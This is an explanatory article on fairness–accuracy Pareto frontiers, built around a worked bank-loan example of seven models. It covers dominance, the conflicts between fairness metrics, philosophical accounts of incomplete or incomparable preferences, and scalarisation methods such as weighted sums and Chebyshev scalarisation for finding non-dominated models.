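# Fairness–accuracy Pareto frontiers: reporting a set of models instead of one best model

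## What is a fairness–accuracy Pareto frontier?

A fairness–accuracy Pareto frontier is the set of machine learning models that no other available model beats on both fairness and accuracy. A model that predicts well overall can still treat groups of people differently. For instance, a bank that uses a model to predict whether borrowers will repay might approve men for loans more often than women. Developers can usually shrink the difference, but doing so often makes the predictions less accurate. A developer who reports the frontier presents all the models on it instead of a single best one, and someone then has to choose among them.

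### A classifier that decides on loans

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes a bank that must grant or refuse a loan before it knows whether the applicant will repay. A classifier is a rule that predicts repayment from what the bank does know (income, past defaults, purchase history). Here $\hat Y=1$ means that the classifier predicts repayment and the bank therefore approves the loan, $Y=1$ means that the records later show repayment, and $S$ is the applicant's group, 0 or 1.

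*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, defines accuracy as the share of predictions that match the recorded outcome, $P(\hat Y=Y)$. It also points out that a classifier that predicts "no fatal traffic accident" for everyone is almost always right but useless for judging risk. Accuracy also counts a bad loan and a missed good customer as equal mistakes, although a lender loses far more on the bad loan; the textbook's credit example assumes six times as much. For this reason, some studies replace accuracy with profit or a broader measure of the decision maker's utility.

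A fairness metric is a formula that turns one idea of fairness between groups into a number. Three of them recur throughout the literature:

| Metric | Formula for group $s$ | In loan terms |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=s)$ | Share of the group's applicants who get a loan |
| True positive rate | $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, S=s)$ | Share of the group's reliable payers who get a loan |
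| Precision | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, S=s)$ | Share of the group's approved borrowers who repay |

Disparity is the size of the difference between the groups on the chosen metric. For approval rates, it is the approval gap, $|P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=0)-P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=1)|$. A model with a smaller disparity is fairer by that metric, but may not be fairer by any other. Researchers call a zero approval gap "demographic parity" and a zero gap in true positive rates "equal opportunity". Hardt, Price and Srebro use the same example to explain equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), saying that people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one.

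### Why the metrics conflict

Fairness measures can conflict when the groups differ in their recorded outcomes. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group repay and 50 of 100 in the other. A group's true positive rate equals its approval rate times its precision, divided by its repayment rate. If the bank approves 50 people in each group and 40 of them repay, approval rates and precision are equal, but the true positive rate is 50 per cent in the first group and 80 per cent in the second. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, restate a related theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova: when repayment rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same error rates in both groups and also give equally reliable predictions for both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016)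 that when repayment rates differ, equal average risk scores are also incompatible with calibration, which requires a score of 70 per cent to mean a 70 per cent chance in every group.

Accuracy can also conflict with equal approval rates. A perfect classifier would approve 80 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, so its approval gap would be 30 percentage points, even though its true positive rate and precision would be 100 per cent in both groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that under equal approval rates the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their repayment rates. This is because a group's approval rate can differ from its repayment rate only through wrong predictions, and by no more than the group's error rate. In this example, the error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15 per cent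 or more.

When predictions are imperfect, requiring equal error rates also reduces a lender's profit. *Classification* reports that in the credit-score data Hardt, Price and Srebro analysed, profit was higher with one threshold for everybody than with equal true and false positive rates, and lowest with equal approval rates. The size of the reduction depends on the lender's costs and on the population, so the ranking from this one dataset may not hold elsewhere.

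### Dominance, and seven models

Some comparisons need no weighing at all. If one model is more accurate than another and also has the smaller gap, nobody who cares only about those two things has a reason to deploy the other. Formally, a model $f'$ dominates a model $f$ if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f')\ge \mathrm{Acc}(f)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Dis}(f')\le \mathrm{Dis}(f),$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict, where Acc is accuracy and Dis is disparity. The Pareto frontier of a collection $M$ consists of its non-dominated models:

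$$\mathrm{PF}(M)=\{f\in M:\ \text{no } f'\in M \text{ dominates } f\}.$$

Wilms and Heitz use "frontier" only for the set of decision rules, while Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, use it for the scores of those models, which form a curve when plotted. The difference matters little as long as each point on the curve can be traced to an actual model.

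Suppose the bank's developers have trained seven models and measured each on the same applicants.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Approval gap (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 18 | On the frontier |
| B | 85 | 10 | On the frontier |
| C | 83 | 5 | On the frontier |
| D | 80 | 2 | On the frontier |
| E | 84 | 12 | B dominates it |
| F | 82 | 6 | C dominates it |
| G | 81 | 4 | On the frontier |

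With two criteria, the frontier is easy to find by hand. Sort the models from most to least accurate and go down the list, keeping a model only if its gap is smaller than every gap so far. A stays because no model is more accurate. B stays because its gap of 10 is smaller than A's 18. E has a gap of 12 and drops out because B is one point more accurate and has a gap two points smaller. C stays with a gap of 5, F drops out with 6, and G and D stay with 4 and 2.

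If the bank accepts the two criteria, it can discard only E and F without deciding how much fairness is worth. Moving from A to D lowers accuracy by six points and narrows the approval gap from 18 points to 2. Dominance alone does not rank these two models, so the ordering it gives is incomplete.

A model with 85 per cent accuracy and a gap of 12 points would not be on the frontier, because B is equally accurate and has a smaller gap. But no model in the table is better than it on both criteria. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, call such a model weakly Pareto optimal. Some methods for finding frontiers guarantee only this weaker property, so developers then have to filter the results.

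### Two pictures with the same name

The table compares accuracy with disparity. Other researchers use "Pareto frontier" for a plot of one group's error rate against the other's. *FairPOT* (2025), which proposes a method for adjusting risk scores, notes both readings in the literature: in some studies the goal is a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and in at least one it is "no unnecessary harm" to any group.

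A model can be dominated on one plot but not on the other. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, imagine a hospital algorithm that correctly diagnoses 90 per cent of Red patients and 50 per cent of Blue patients, so its error rates are 10 and 50 per cent. On a plot of group errors, it would dominate a second algorithm with error rates of 40 and 50 per cent, which is worse for Red patients and no better for Blue ones. On a plot of accuracy against the difference in error rates, neither would dominate the other, because the second algorithm is less accurate but reduces the difference from 40 points to 10, only by misdiagnosing more Red patients.

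Liang and colleagues combine the two pictures by defining one algorithm as dominating another if neither group's error is higher and the difference between the errors is no larger, with at least one of these strictly better. They call the set of undominated algorithms the fairness-accuracy frontier and use "Pareto frontier" only for the plot of group errors. Whether the two frontiers coincide depends on the inputs. The inputs are "group-balanced" if Red patients have the lower error rate under the algorithm that is best for them, and Blue patients have the lower error rate under the one that is best for them. The two frontiers are then identical, so no amount of weight on fairness can justify raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap. The inputs are "group-skewed" if the same group has the lower error rate under both algorithms, which can happen when a hospital records the data of high-income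 patients more carefully. The fairness-accuracy frontier then has an extra stretch along which both groups' errors rise and the gap between them shrinks.

Some people might choose a point on that stretch. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Fisman and co-authors on dividing payoffs, in which 31 per cent of subjects had preferences that allow for a more equal division even when it leaves people worse off. The figure shows only that such preferences exist, because dividing payoffs in a laboratory is quite different from making medical diagnoses.

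More recent work has kept the names distinct. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) scores each algorithm on two accuracy components and a disparity, and uses "Pareto frontier" for the frontier that ignores fairness. *What is Fair?* (2019), by Balashankar and colleagues, applies Pareto efficiency to the accuracies of subgroups. Their method relaxes a fairness requirement only where the new point dominates the old one on those accuracies. The meaning of "Pareto frontier" varies between papers, so readers should check the axes first.

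### What a frontier depends on

Whether a model is non-dominated depends on the models, data and criteria used in the comparison. Changing any of these can move it on or off the frontier.

The frontier depends on which models are considered. If the bank's developers train an eighth model, H, with 85 per cent accuracy and a gap of 5 points, then H dominates both B and C, and the frontier becomes A, H, G and D. The set can also grow without new training if the designer may randomise between models, as Liang and colleagues allow. A bank that tossed a coin for each applicant, using C on heads and D on tails, would expect an accuracy of 81.5 per cent and an approval gap of at most 3.5 points. That beats G, so G belongs on the frontier only if the bank rules out lotteries, which it may well want to do when people's loans are at stake. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable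 Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by writing the frontier as a function, $T^*(\mathcal F)$, of the set $\mathcal F$ of classifiers under consideration.

Wilms and Heitz argue that earlier methods cannot establish whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, because they search only one class of models, such as neural networks or logistic regression. In US discrimination law, a less discriminatory alternative is another practice that meets the same legitimate need with less disparity. Wilms and Heitz instead derive the frontier over all possible decision rules. They find that its location depends only on the population, the fairness score, and how the decision maker and the people affected value the outcomes. This frontier is a firmer benchmark than seven models from one team. But it includes rules that treat applicants differently by group, and Wilms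 and Heitz acknowledge that the law may prohibit these. A bank could therefore have no lawful way to reach the frontier.

A frontier also depends on the data. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) compared classifiers that could use group membership with classifiers that could not, under the same two fairness requirements. Without group membership, accuracy fell by 3 per cent on Adult, a widely used income dataset, and by 10 per cent on the Law dataset. A frontier computed from one bank's customers is therefore weak evidence about the frontier for another's. The study also found that a classifier could typically satisfy one group metric exactly with little loss of accuracy, but that satisfying two tended to reduce accuracy more.

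The frontier depends on how fairness and performance are measured. If E had a much smaller gap in true positive rates than B, a bank that judged fairness by that gap would have to put E back on its list. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) tested models that predict survival times on the FLCHAIN dataset, varying how strongly training penalised unequal treatment of similar individuals. Three settings were on the frontier when performance was judged by the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. Only one remained under the integrated Brier score, which measures the error in predicted survival probabilities. The predictions and the fairness measure were the same in both cases.

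### Where the idea came from

The Pareto frontier is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). In economics, an allocation is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with several goals at once, applies the same test to designs, so a design is Pareto optimal if no change can improve one goal without making another worse. Machine learning researchers were using multi-objective optimisation well before fairness became a concern. Liu and Vicente list work that traded accuracy against the complexity of neural networks and decision trees.

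Fairness researchers studied the trade-off before they adopted the Pareto vocabulary. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) looked for the most accurate classifier that does not discriminate, and they already wrote in the abstract of a "theoretically optimal trade-off between accuracy and non-discrimination". Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, varied the weight on a fairness penalty to compute what they called the efficient frontier, and compared how much accuracy was lost to fairness across six datasets. Wei and Niethammer later wrote that their own work appeared to be the first in the field to advocate an important role for Pareto optimality. That claim is hard to accept as stated, given Berk and colleagues' curves and the 2019 work on subgroup accuracies, but Wei and Niethammer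 were early in treating the whole frontier as what a developer should deliver. At about the same time, Liu and Vicente still called the conflict between accuracy and fairness a new topic in multi-objective machine learning, and knew of only a few methods that could compute a substantial part of the curve.

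## Does a set of non-dominated models amount to an incomplete ordering of values?

Dominance leaves some pairs of the bank's models unranked, such as A, which is more accurate, and D, which has the smaller approval gap. One explanation is that the bank has a view on how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth, but the definition of dominance leaves it out. Another is that accuracy and fairness can't be measured on a common scale, so neither model is better, nor are they equally good. Both explanations fit the same frontier, but economists and philosophers have developed ways to distinguish them, mostly without machine learning in mind.

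### The completeness axiom

Theories of rational choice usually start from a relation $x\succsim y$, meaning that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. The completeness axiom requires that for any two options $x$ and $y$,

$$x\succsim y\quad\text{or}\quad y\succsim x.$$

If only one of these holds, one option is better than the other. If both hold, the options are equally good. Completeness therefore allows three results for any pair: better, worse or equal. Physical weight works this way. One object is heavier than another, lighter, or equally heavy, as Kozlovski (2023) points out in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*

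To check dominance against the axiom, let $f'\succsim f$ mean that $f'$ has at least the accuracy of $f$ and at most its disparity. The axiom fails because A has a larger disparity than D and D is less accurate than A, so neither is at least as good as the other. The seven models in the table make 21 pairs, and dominance ranks only two of them, B above E and C above F. Adding a third criterion, such as profit, could not rank any of the other 19, because each model in those pairs would still be worse than the other on one of the first two criteria.

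Dominance is transitive: if $x\succsim y$ and $y\succsim z$, then $x\succsim z$. A transitive ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial ordering.

The standard economic model of rational choice assumes complete preferences, but Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality does not require them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that some economists describe incomplete preferences as "bounded rationality", and objects that the phrase suggests a flaw or a lack of information. Wang's counterexample is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would probably still have been hard.

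### Maximal and optimal models

An incomplete ordering can still guide a choice. The economist Amartya Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) is partly about choices people must make before they have finished judging the options. *Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016) applies the distinction to theories of justice.

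Under dominance, none of the bank's seven models is optimal, because the most accurate model (A) is not the one with the smallest gap (D). The five on the frontier are maximal, since a Pareto frontier is the set of maximal models under dominance. If the ordering were complete, every maximal model would also be optimal.

Sen argues that a chooser who has found a maximal option has done what reason requires, even if no optimal option exists. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the donkey had a good reason to go to one of them. A bank that kept using E because it could not decide between B and C would make the same mistake, since B is better than E on both criteria. But Sen accepts that reasoning alone cannot settle which of the maximal options to take.

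Sen distinguishes two kinds of incompleteness. It is tentative if more information or more thought might still remove it, and assertive if the chooser has reasoned as far as possible and concludes that the pair has no ranking. His example of the assertive kind is Ashraf, who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from murdering a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Nobody would be killed in Nineveh. Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs easily, and would let Nineveh be destroyed to save the whole of Syria.

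The bank's hesitation between B and C is tentative if the directors are waiting for a study of what happens to reliable applicants whom the bank refuses, and assertive if they have read every such study and still find no ranking. The frontier would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the models' accuracy and approval gaps.

A lack of common units does not explain the problem. Sen points out that someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without a common unit. Conversely, the bank's accuracy and approval gap are both in percentage points, but a point of one is not necessarily worth a point of the other.

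### Dominance as agreement among weights

For a chooser with a trade-off weight of $\lambda$, one point of disparity is worth $\lambda$ points of accuracy. The chooser can then give each model a single score,

$$S_\lambda(f)=\mathrm{Acc}(f)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Dis}(f),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and these scores rank every pair. One model dominates another exactly when it scores at least as high at every non-negative weight, and higher at some.

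If a model is at least as accurate as another and its gap is no larger, it scores at least as well at every weight. Conversely, a model that scores at least as well at every weight must be at least as accurate, because at $\lambda=0$ the score is just the accuracy. Its gap cannot be larger either, because a large enough weight on a larger gap would outweigh any lead in accuracy. For example, A is one point more accurate than B but has a gap eight points larger, so A scores lower than B once the weight exceeds 0.125.

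Dominance is therefore the ranking we get when we allow every non-negative weight. These include the weight of someone who would give up no accuracy to close the gap and that of someone who would give up 50 points of accuracy to narrow it by one point. Few people would find both acceptable. If the bank's directors can rule out the extremes, they can rank more pairs of models without agreeing on an exact weight.

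Suppose that all the directors accept a weight somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. The models then score as follows:

| Model | Score at weight 0.2 | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.4 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| B | 83.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| C | 82.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| D | 79.6 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| E | 81.6 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| F | 80.8 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| G | 80.2 | 79.4 | 79.0 |

The difference between two models' scores changes linearly with the weight, so a model that is ahead at both 0.2 and 0.5 is ahead at every weight in between. Over this range, B is ahead of A and E, and C is ahead of D, F and G, which leaves only B and C. These two tie at 0.4, with B ahead at lower weights and C ahead at higher ones.

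The directors now rank 12 of the 21 pairs instead of two. They still don't rank A against C, but this no longer affects their choice, because B is better than A at every weight they accept. Sen makes a similar point about politics. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the ideal society, particularly about how much to leave to markets, but both wanted to abolish slavery. Similarly, a director with a weight of 0.2 and another with 0.5 have different favourites but can agree to discard five models.

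G is on the original frontier because the agreement concerns pairs of models. No weight makes G the best of the seven, because C scores higher at any weight below 2 and D scores higher at any weight above 0.5. But no single model beats G at all weights, so none dominates it. A bank that refused any gap above 4 points and then wanted the most accurate model would choose G, although no constant weight leads to that choice.

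Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, give this idea a general form. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that produce each outcome with a known probability. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the standard theory represents a person's preferences with one such function. If the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms but may be incomplete, a set $U$ of utility functions takes its place:

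$$p\succsim q\iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)\quad\text{for every } u\in U.$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of outcome $x$ under the two lotteries. One lottery is at least as good as another only if every function in $U$ gives it at least as high an expected value. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Even one person's incomplete ordering then works like a committee whose members must all agree. In the bank's case, each member corresponds to one weight. Complete preferences need only a single weight, while dominance requires agreement across all weights from zero upwards.

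So a frontier gives an incomplete ordering in the formal sense. But the theorem describes the structure of incomplete preferences, not why someone has them. The directors might hold a range of weights because they disagree with one another, don't know the right weight, or think several weights are equally defensible.

### Incomparable or equally good?

Suppose that the directors cannot say whether B or C is better. They may think the two equally good, in which case they can toss a coin. Or they may find them incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. (Wang's word for this is "incommensurable", which other writers reserve for things that have no common unit of measurement.)

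Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell the two apart. Suppose that someone prefers neither $x$ nor $y$, and that a third option, $x^+$, is slightly better than $x$. If $x$ and $y$ were equally good, $x^+$ would be better than $y$. So if the person still has no preference between $x^+$ and $y$, then $x$ and $y$ were not equally good. Kozlovski gives the example of choosing between careers as a musician and an accountant. An extra $500 a year improves the accounting job, but someone torn between the careers will probably still be torn.

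The bank can run the same test. Suppose its developers raise B's accuracy from 85 to 85.1 per cent without changing the gap. A director with a weight of exactly 0.4, who thought B and C equally good, now prefers the improved B. Directors who accept every weight from 0.2 to 0.5 still have no preference, because at a weight of 0.5 C scores 80.5 and the improved B scores 80.1. B's accuracy would have to rise by half a point before they could rank it above C.

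The test has to be run on people's preferences, because the bank learns nothing from running it on the frontier. The improved B dominates the old B but does not dominate C, and the same happens with any two frontier models with different scores if the improvement is small enough. By that standard, no two such models would be equally good, whatever the directors thought.

Wang develops this into a general argument about multi-objective optimisation. Pareto optimality depends on the options' scores, while incomparability depends on the chooser's preferences, so Pareto optimality cannot separate incomparable options from equal ones. For example, a shopper might have to choose between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, because switching in either direction means giving up some of one fruit. This holds whether the shopper is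 indifferent between the bundles or finds them incomparable.

Pareto optimality also does not distinguish either case from a clear preference. In Wang's deliberately absurd example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, because the first option comes without the cake. Similarly, if the bank had a model with 85.9 per cent accuracy and a gap of 1 point, almost everybody would prefer it to A, but A would still be on the frontier because it is a tenth of a point more accurate.

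Wang accepts that frontiers are only meant to remove the worst options and leave the rest to people, and gives the example of researchers who plotted frontiers for rules on distributing donated livers and left the choice among the rules to policymakers. The objection is that later steps in the usual procedure do not distinguish incomparable options from comparable ones. If developers combine the criteria into a single score with fixed weights, each option must be better than, worse than or equal to any other, so incomparability is ruled out from the start.

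Past choices also tell us little about how someone ranks the options. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or had no preference until they thought about it. Similarly, if a bank deployed model C, that would not show that it considered C better than B.

Wang proposes giving a system several scoring functions with slightly different weights and having it rank one option above another only when all the functions agree. The proposal is conceptual and untested. It comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. The directors' range of 0.2 to 0.5 would work the same way if every weight in it were permissible.

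But the same procedure would give the same results if there were a single right weight and the directors knew only that it lay between 0.2 and 0.5. Wang acknowledges that the approach is close to robust optimisation, which plans for uncertainty about the correct weights, but insists that the two rest on different assumptions. The calculation cannot show which assumption is true. The procedure also makes ties very rare, because two models can score the same at every weight in a range only if they have the same accuracy and the same gap. It treats any other pair as ranked or incomparable.

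### Ignorance, parity and coarse grades

Philosophers disagree about why a small improvement can fail to settle a choice. In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen compare three accounts using the example of a company hiring an ethicist. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers, and Connie is a computer scientist from industry. A machine learning system scores Alex at 0.90 and Bill at 0.89, because Alex has published one more paper. The recruiters wonder whether it makes sense to score Connie on the same scale.

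On one account, which Sahlgren and Laitinen call eliminativism and associate with Donald Regan, every pair has a ranking, and people hesitate only because they do not know it. On this account, there is a correct weight for the bank to use, and the bank should investigate further. If that weight were 0.3, B would be better than C whether or not anybody knew it.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that ignorance cannot explain every case. Her example, which Goodman (2021) reports in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet based only on taste. The chooser has tried both and is the authority on how they taste, so missing information cannot explain the hesitation. If whipped cream improves the pie but still does not settle the choice, the pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty either. The argument is persuasive for a choice based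 on taste, but it is weaker for loans, because a bank is not the authority on how much an unequal approval rate matters to the people it refuses, and its directors could be wrong about that.

Chang holds that such options can be compared and are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. The pie with cream may be on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the plain pie, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

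Chang argues that such options are comparable at all by using what philosophers call the chaining argument. We can compare B with a series of models that all have a gap of 5 points. The series starts at 70 per cent accuracy and improves in small steps until it reaches C at 83 per cent. B is clearly better than the first model, at least for these directors. She holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, B is comparable with every model in the series, including C.

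Someone who compares models using weights can reject that premise. With weights from 0.2 to 0.5, B is better than every model in the series with an accuracy of up to 82.5 per cent, and unranked against any model with a higher accuracy. A tiny difference in accuracy can therefore determine whether B is better than a model or unranked against it. Chang could reply that B and the models above 82.5 per cent are on a par rather than incomparable, and the scores are compatible with either description.

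Goodman applies parity to fairness metrics. Researchers have shown that several of these metrics conflict, and he infers that some are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one another with respect to fairness. People must then commit to one, and on Chang's view the commitment itself gives them a new reason to choose it. But the conflict shows only that a classifier cannot satisfy all the metrics at once, and one of them might still be the right one for lending. Goodman also relies on the view that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, on which reasonable people can disagree indefinitely. That gives his conclusion more support, although we would also expect lasting disagreement if the right answer were very hard to find.

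On a third account, by Nien-hê Hsieh, values can come in coarse grades, or "clumps". A teacher may give two essays the same top grade although one is slightly better argued, and for the purpose of grading they are exactly equal. Alex and Bill might both be "top-notch" candidates despite their different scores. On this account, small improvements often make no difference because they do not lift the option into the next grade. The account also preserves the completeness axiom. If the directors put B and C in the same grade, they can pick either.

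It is hard to decide how fine the grades should be. Finer grades might separate B from C. With coarser grades, B and E might share one, and the bank would have to treat them as equally good even though B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. A bank that used grades would therefore still need to apply dominance within each grade.

The choice between these accounts can matter in practice. Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss a Finnish rule under which employers may favour a candidate from an underrepresented group who has "roughly the same qualifications" as another. If every difference in score reflects a real difference in merit, an employer who hires the lower-scoring candidate hires the worse one and needs some other reason, such as equity, to justify it. The two candidates can be equally good on Hsieh's account, and neither has to be worse on Chang's. A bank that gave up a point of accuracy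 to narrow its approval gap would face the same question about whether it had chosen a worse model.

### When fairness itself gives a reason

Sahlgren and Laitinen warn against treating every trade-off as a hard choice in Chang's sense. On her account, options are on a par when the facts of the case give no further reasons for choosing between them. If that were true of every trade-off in fair machine learning, no consideration of fairness could favour one answer over another until somebody made a commitment or held a vote.

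They give the example of a democratic procedure that ends in a decision to give the largest benefit to the worst off. One could defend the decision by pointing to the procedure, or by arguing that fairness requires giving priority to the worst off, in which case the decision would have been right without the vote. Anyone who calls the trade-off a hard choice from the outset has ruled out the second defence without arguing against it.

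Some conflicts may also be temporary. Sahlgren and Laitinen cite work suggesting that certain fairness definitions are compatible in principle and conflict only because of present circumstances, such as differences in how attributes are distributed across groups. Competing metrics might then be partial measures of one larger value, overall fairness, which people could use to compare them. The directors should therefore look for reasons to prefer some weights over others before concluding that there are none, although this does not prove that a correct weight exists for the bank. An argument that persuaded them to lower the top of their range from 0.5 to 0.35 would rule out C.

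### Trading one model for another

Incomplete preferences create a risk when someone chooses more than once. Suppose the bank uses B and considers only whether to replace it with D. Dominance does not rank the pair, so the bank may switch. A year later it considers only whether to replace D with E. E is four points more accurate but its gap is ten points larger, so dominance does not rank that pair either, and the bank switches again.

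The bank has moved from a model with 85 per cent accuracy and a 10-point gap to one with 84 per cent accuracy and a 12-point gap. Each replacement was permissible, but the bank's model is now worse than the original on both criteria.

A bank with a fixed weight could not make both moves. Replacing B with D makes sense only if a point of disparity is worth at least 0.625 points of accuracy, and replacing D with E only if that point is worth at most 0.4. Economists have often used examples like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

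The standard reply is that the bank only needs to remember the models it has given up and refuse any model that one of them dominates. It may still replace B with D, but it must then refuse E. This policy does not require a weight, and it keeps the bank from ending up with a model worse on both criteria than one it used to have.

This answers the objection, but two banks with the same values may now have to act differently when they face the same pair of models. A bank that started with D may move to E, while a bank that gave up B for D may not. This is less strange than it sounds, because only the second bank had the chance to keep B. If B were still available to both banks, they could avoid the problem by comparing all three models at once, since E is not maximal in that set. In practice, the policy works only if the bank keeps the results of its old models and the people who choose the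 next model consult them.

Partial agreement on weights also offers some protection. Directors who accept only weights from 0.2 to 0.5 would never replace B with D, because B scores higher than D at every weight in that range.

### What an unranked pair can mean

A frontier is an incomplete ordering of models, but this alone is little evidence about anyone's values. Dominance leaves B and C unranked because its definition contains no weights, so they would stay unranked even if every director had a weight of exactly 0.3 and preferred B without hesitation.

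To find out whether the values themselves are incomparable, the bank would have to ask the directors. If each director gives a precise weight but the weights differ, the directors disagree, though each may still find the choice easy. If learning more about the refused applicants would change their minds, the incompleteness is tentative in Sen's sense. There would be good evidence that B and C are incomparable or on a par only if well-informed directors still found both models defensible, and continued to do so after B was slightly improved. Even then, a supporter of the ignorance account could say that the directors had missed something.

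## How are the models on the frontier found?

The bank's developers can find the frontier among seven trained models by sorting them in a table. But a logistic regression or a neural network is a family of models, one for each setting of its parameters, and developers can't train and test them all. They have to search the family for non-dominated models, and gradient descent, the standard training tool, improves only one number at a time.

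Most methods use scalarisation, which combines several criteria into one number so that a single best model exists. Each run gives one model, so the developers change the settings and run it again until they have a set. Other methods work on both criteria at once, or adjust a model after training it. If we suppose that a search could return any of the seven models, we can use them to see where the methods differ.

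### Weighted sums

The simplest scalarisation is the weighted sum, the score $S_\lambda(f)=\mathrm{Acc}(f)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Dis}(f)$ from the previous section. The developers pick a trade-off weight $\lambda$, train a model to maximise the score, and repeat with other weights. In the bank's table, A has the best score at weights below 0.125, B between 0.125 and 0.4, C between 0.4 and 1, and D above 1. As the previous section showed, G does not have the best score at any weight.

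On a plot, G sits in a dent in the frontier, behind the straight line from C to D. A frontier with such dents is called non-convex, and no choice of weights will produce the models inside the dents.

Wei and Niethammer claim that almost all fairness methods that intervene during training are weighted sums in disguise, because they minimise

$$\mathrm{error}(\theta)+\lambda\times\mathrm{unfairness}(\theta),$$

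where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If so, these methods would all miss models like G. The claim is right about methods that add a penalty for unfairness. Wei and Niethammer also apply it to methods that set a limit on unfairness, and there it goes too far. A limit of 4 points leads to G, which no penalty can do. Limits and penalties are sure to lead to the same models only if the frontier has no dents.

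### Chebyshev scalarisation

Wei and Niethammer use Chebyshev scalarisation instead. It starts from the ideal point, which combines the best value of each criterion taken separately. For the bank, this is 86 per cent accuracy (A's) and a gap of 2 points (D's), which no single model achieves. The method measures how far a model falls short on each criterion, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the larger result:

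$$\min_f\ \max\{\,w_A\,(86-\mathrm{Acc}(f)),\ \ w_D\,(\mathrm{Dis}(f)-2)\,\}.$$

With a weight of 1 on accuracy and 2 on the gap, G's shortfalls of 5 and 2 points become 5 and 4, so its score is 5, the larger of the two. C and D both score 6, F scores 8, and the others score 16 or more. The search returns G because it has the lowest score.

The table below shows the weights at which each model scores best. In the Chebyshev column, the weight on accuracy stays at 1 and only the weight on the gap changes.

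| Model | Weighted sum | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.125 | Below 0.06 |
| B | 0.125 to 0.4 | 0.06 to 0.375 |
| C | 0.4 to 1 | 0.375 to 1.67 |
| G | Never | 1.67 to 3 |
| D | Above 1 | Above 3 |

The weights mean different things in the two columns. In a weighted sum, a weight of 2 means that one point of disparity is worth two points of accuracy. In Chebyshev scalarisation, it means that the shortfall allowed on disparity is half the shortfall allowed on accuracy. If a director set the weight at 2, the developers would get D with one method and G with the other.

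The Chebyshev method can return any model on the frontier, given suitable weights, but it may also return a model that is only weakly Pareto optimal. For example, G would dominate an eighth model with 81 per cent accuracy and a gap of 4.5 points, but at weights of 1 and 2 both would score 5, so they would tie.

Wei and Niethammer tested the method with neural networks on the Adult income data and, for predicting reoffending, on criminal records published by the news organisation ProPublica. They measured performance by cross-entropy, a prediction loss that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. They measured fairness by the estimated effect of group membership on the prediction, among people who could plausibly have belonged to either group given the rest of their data. They rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1, trained a network for each of 15 weights on each of 100 splits of the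 data, and deleted the dominated networks. Of the 1,500 networks for each task, 44 remained for the income data by gender, 33 for the income data by race, and 89 for the criminal records. A rival method, which trains a second network to guess people's group from the predictions and rewards the first for preventing this, left 13, 9 and 27 respectively.

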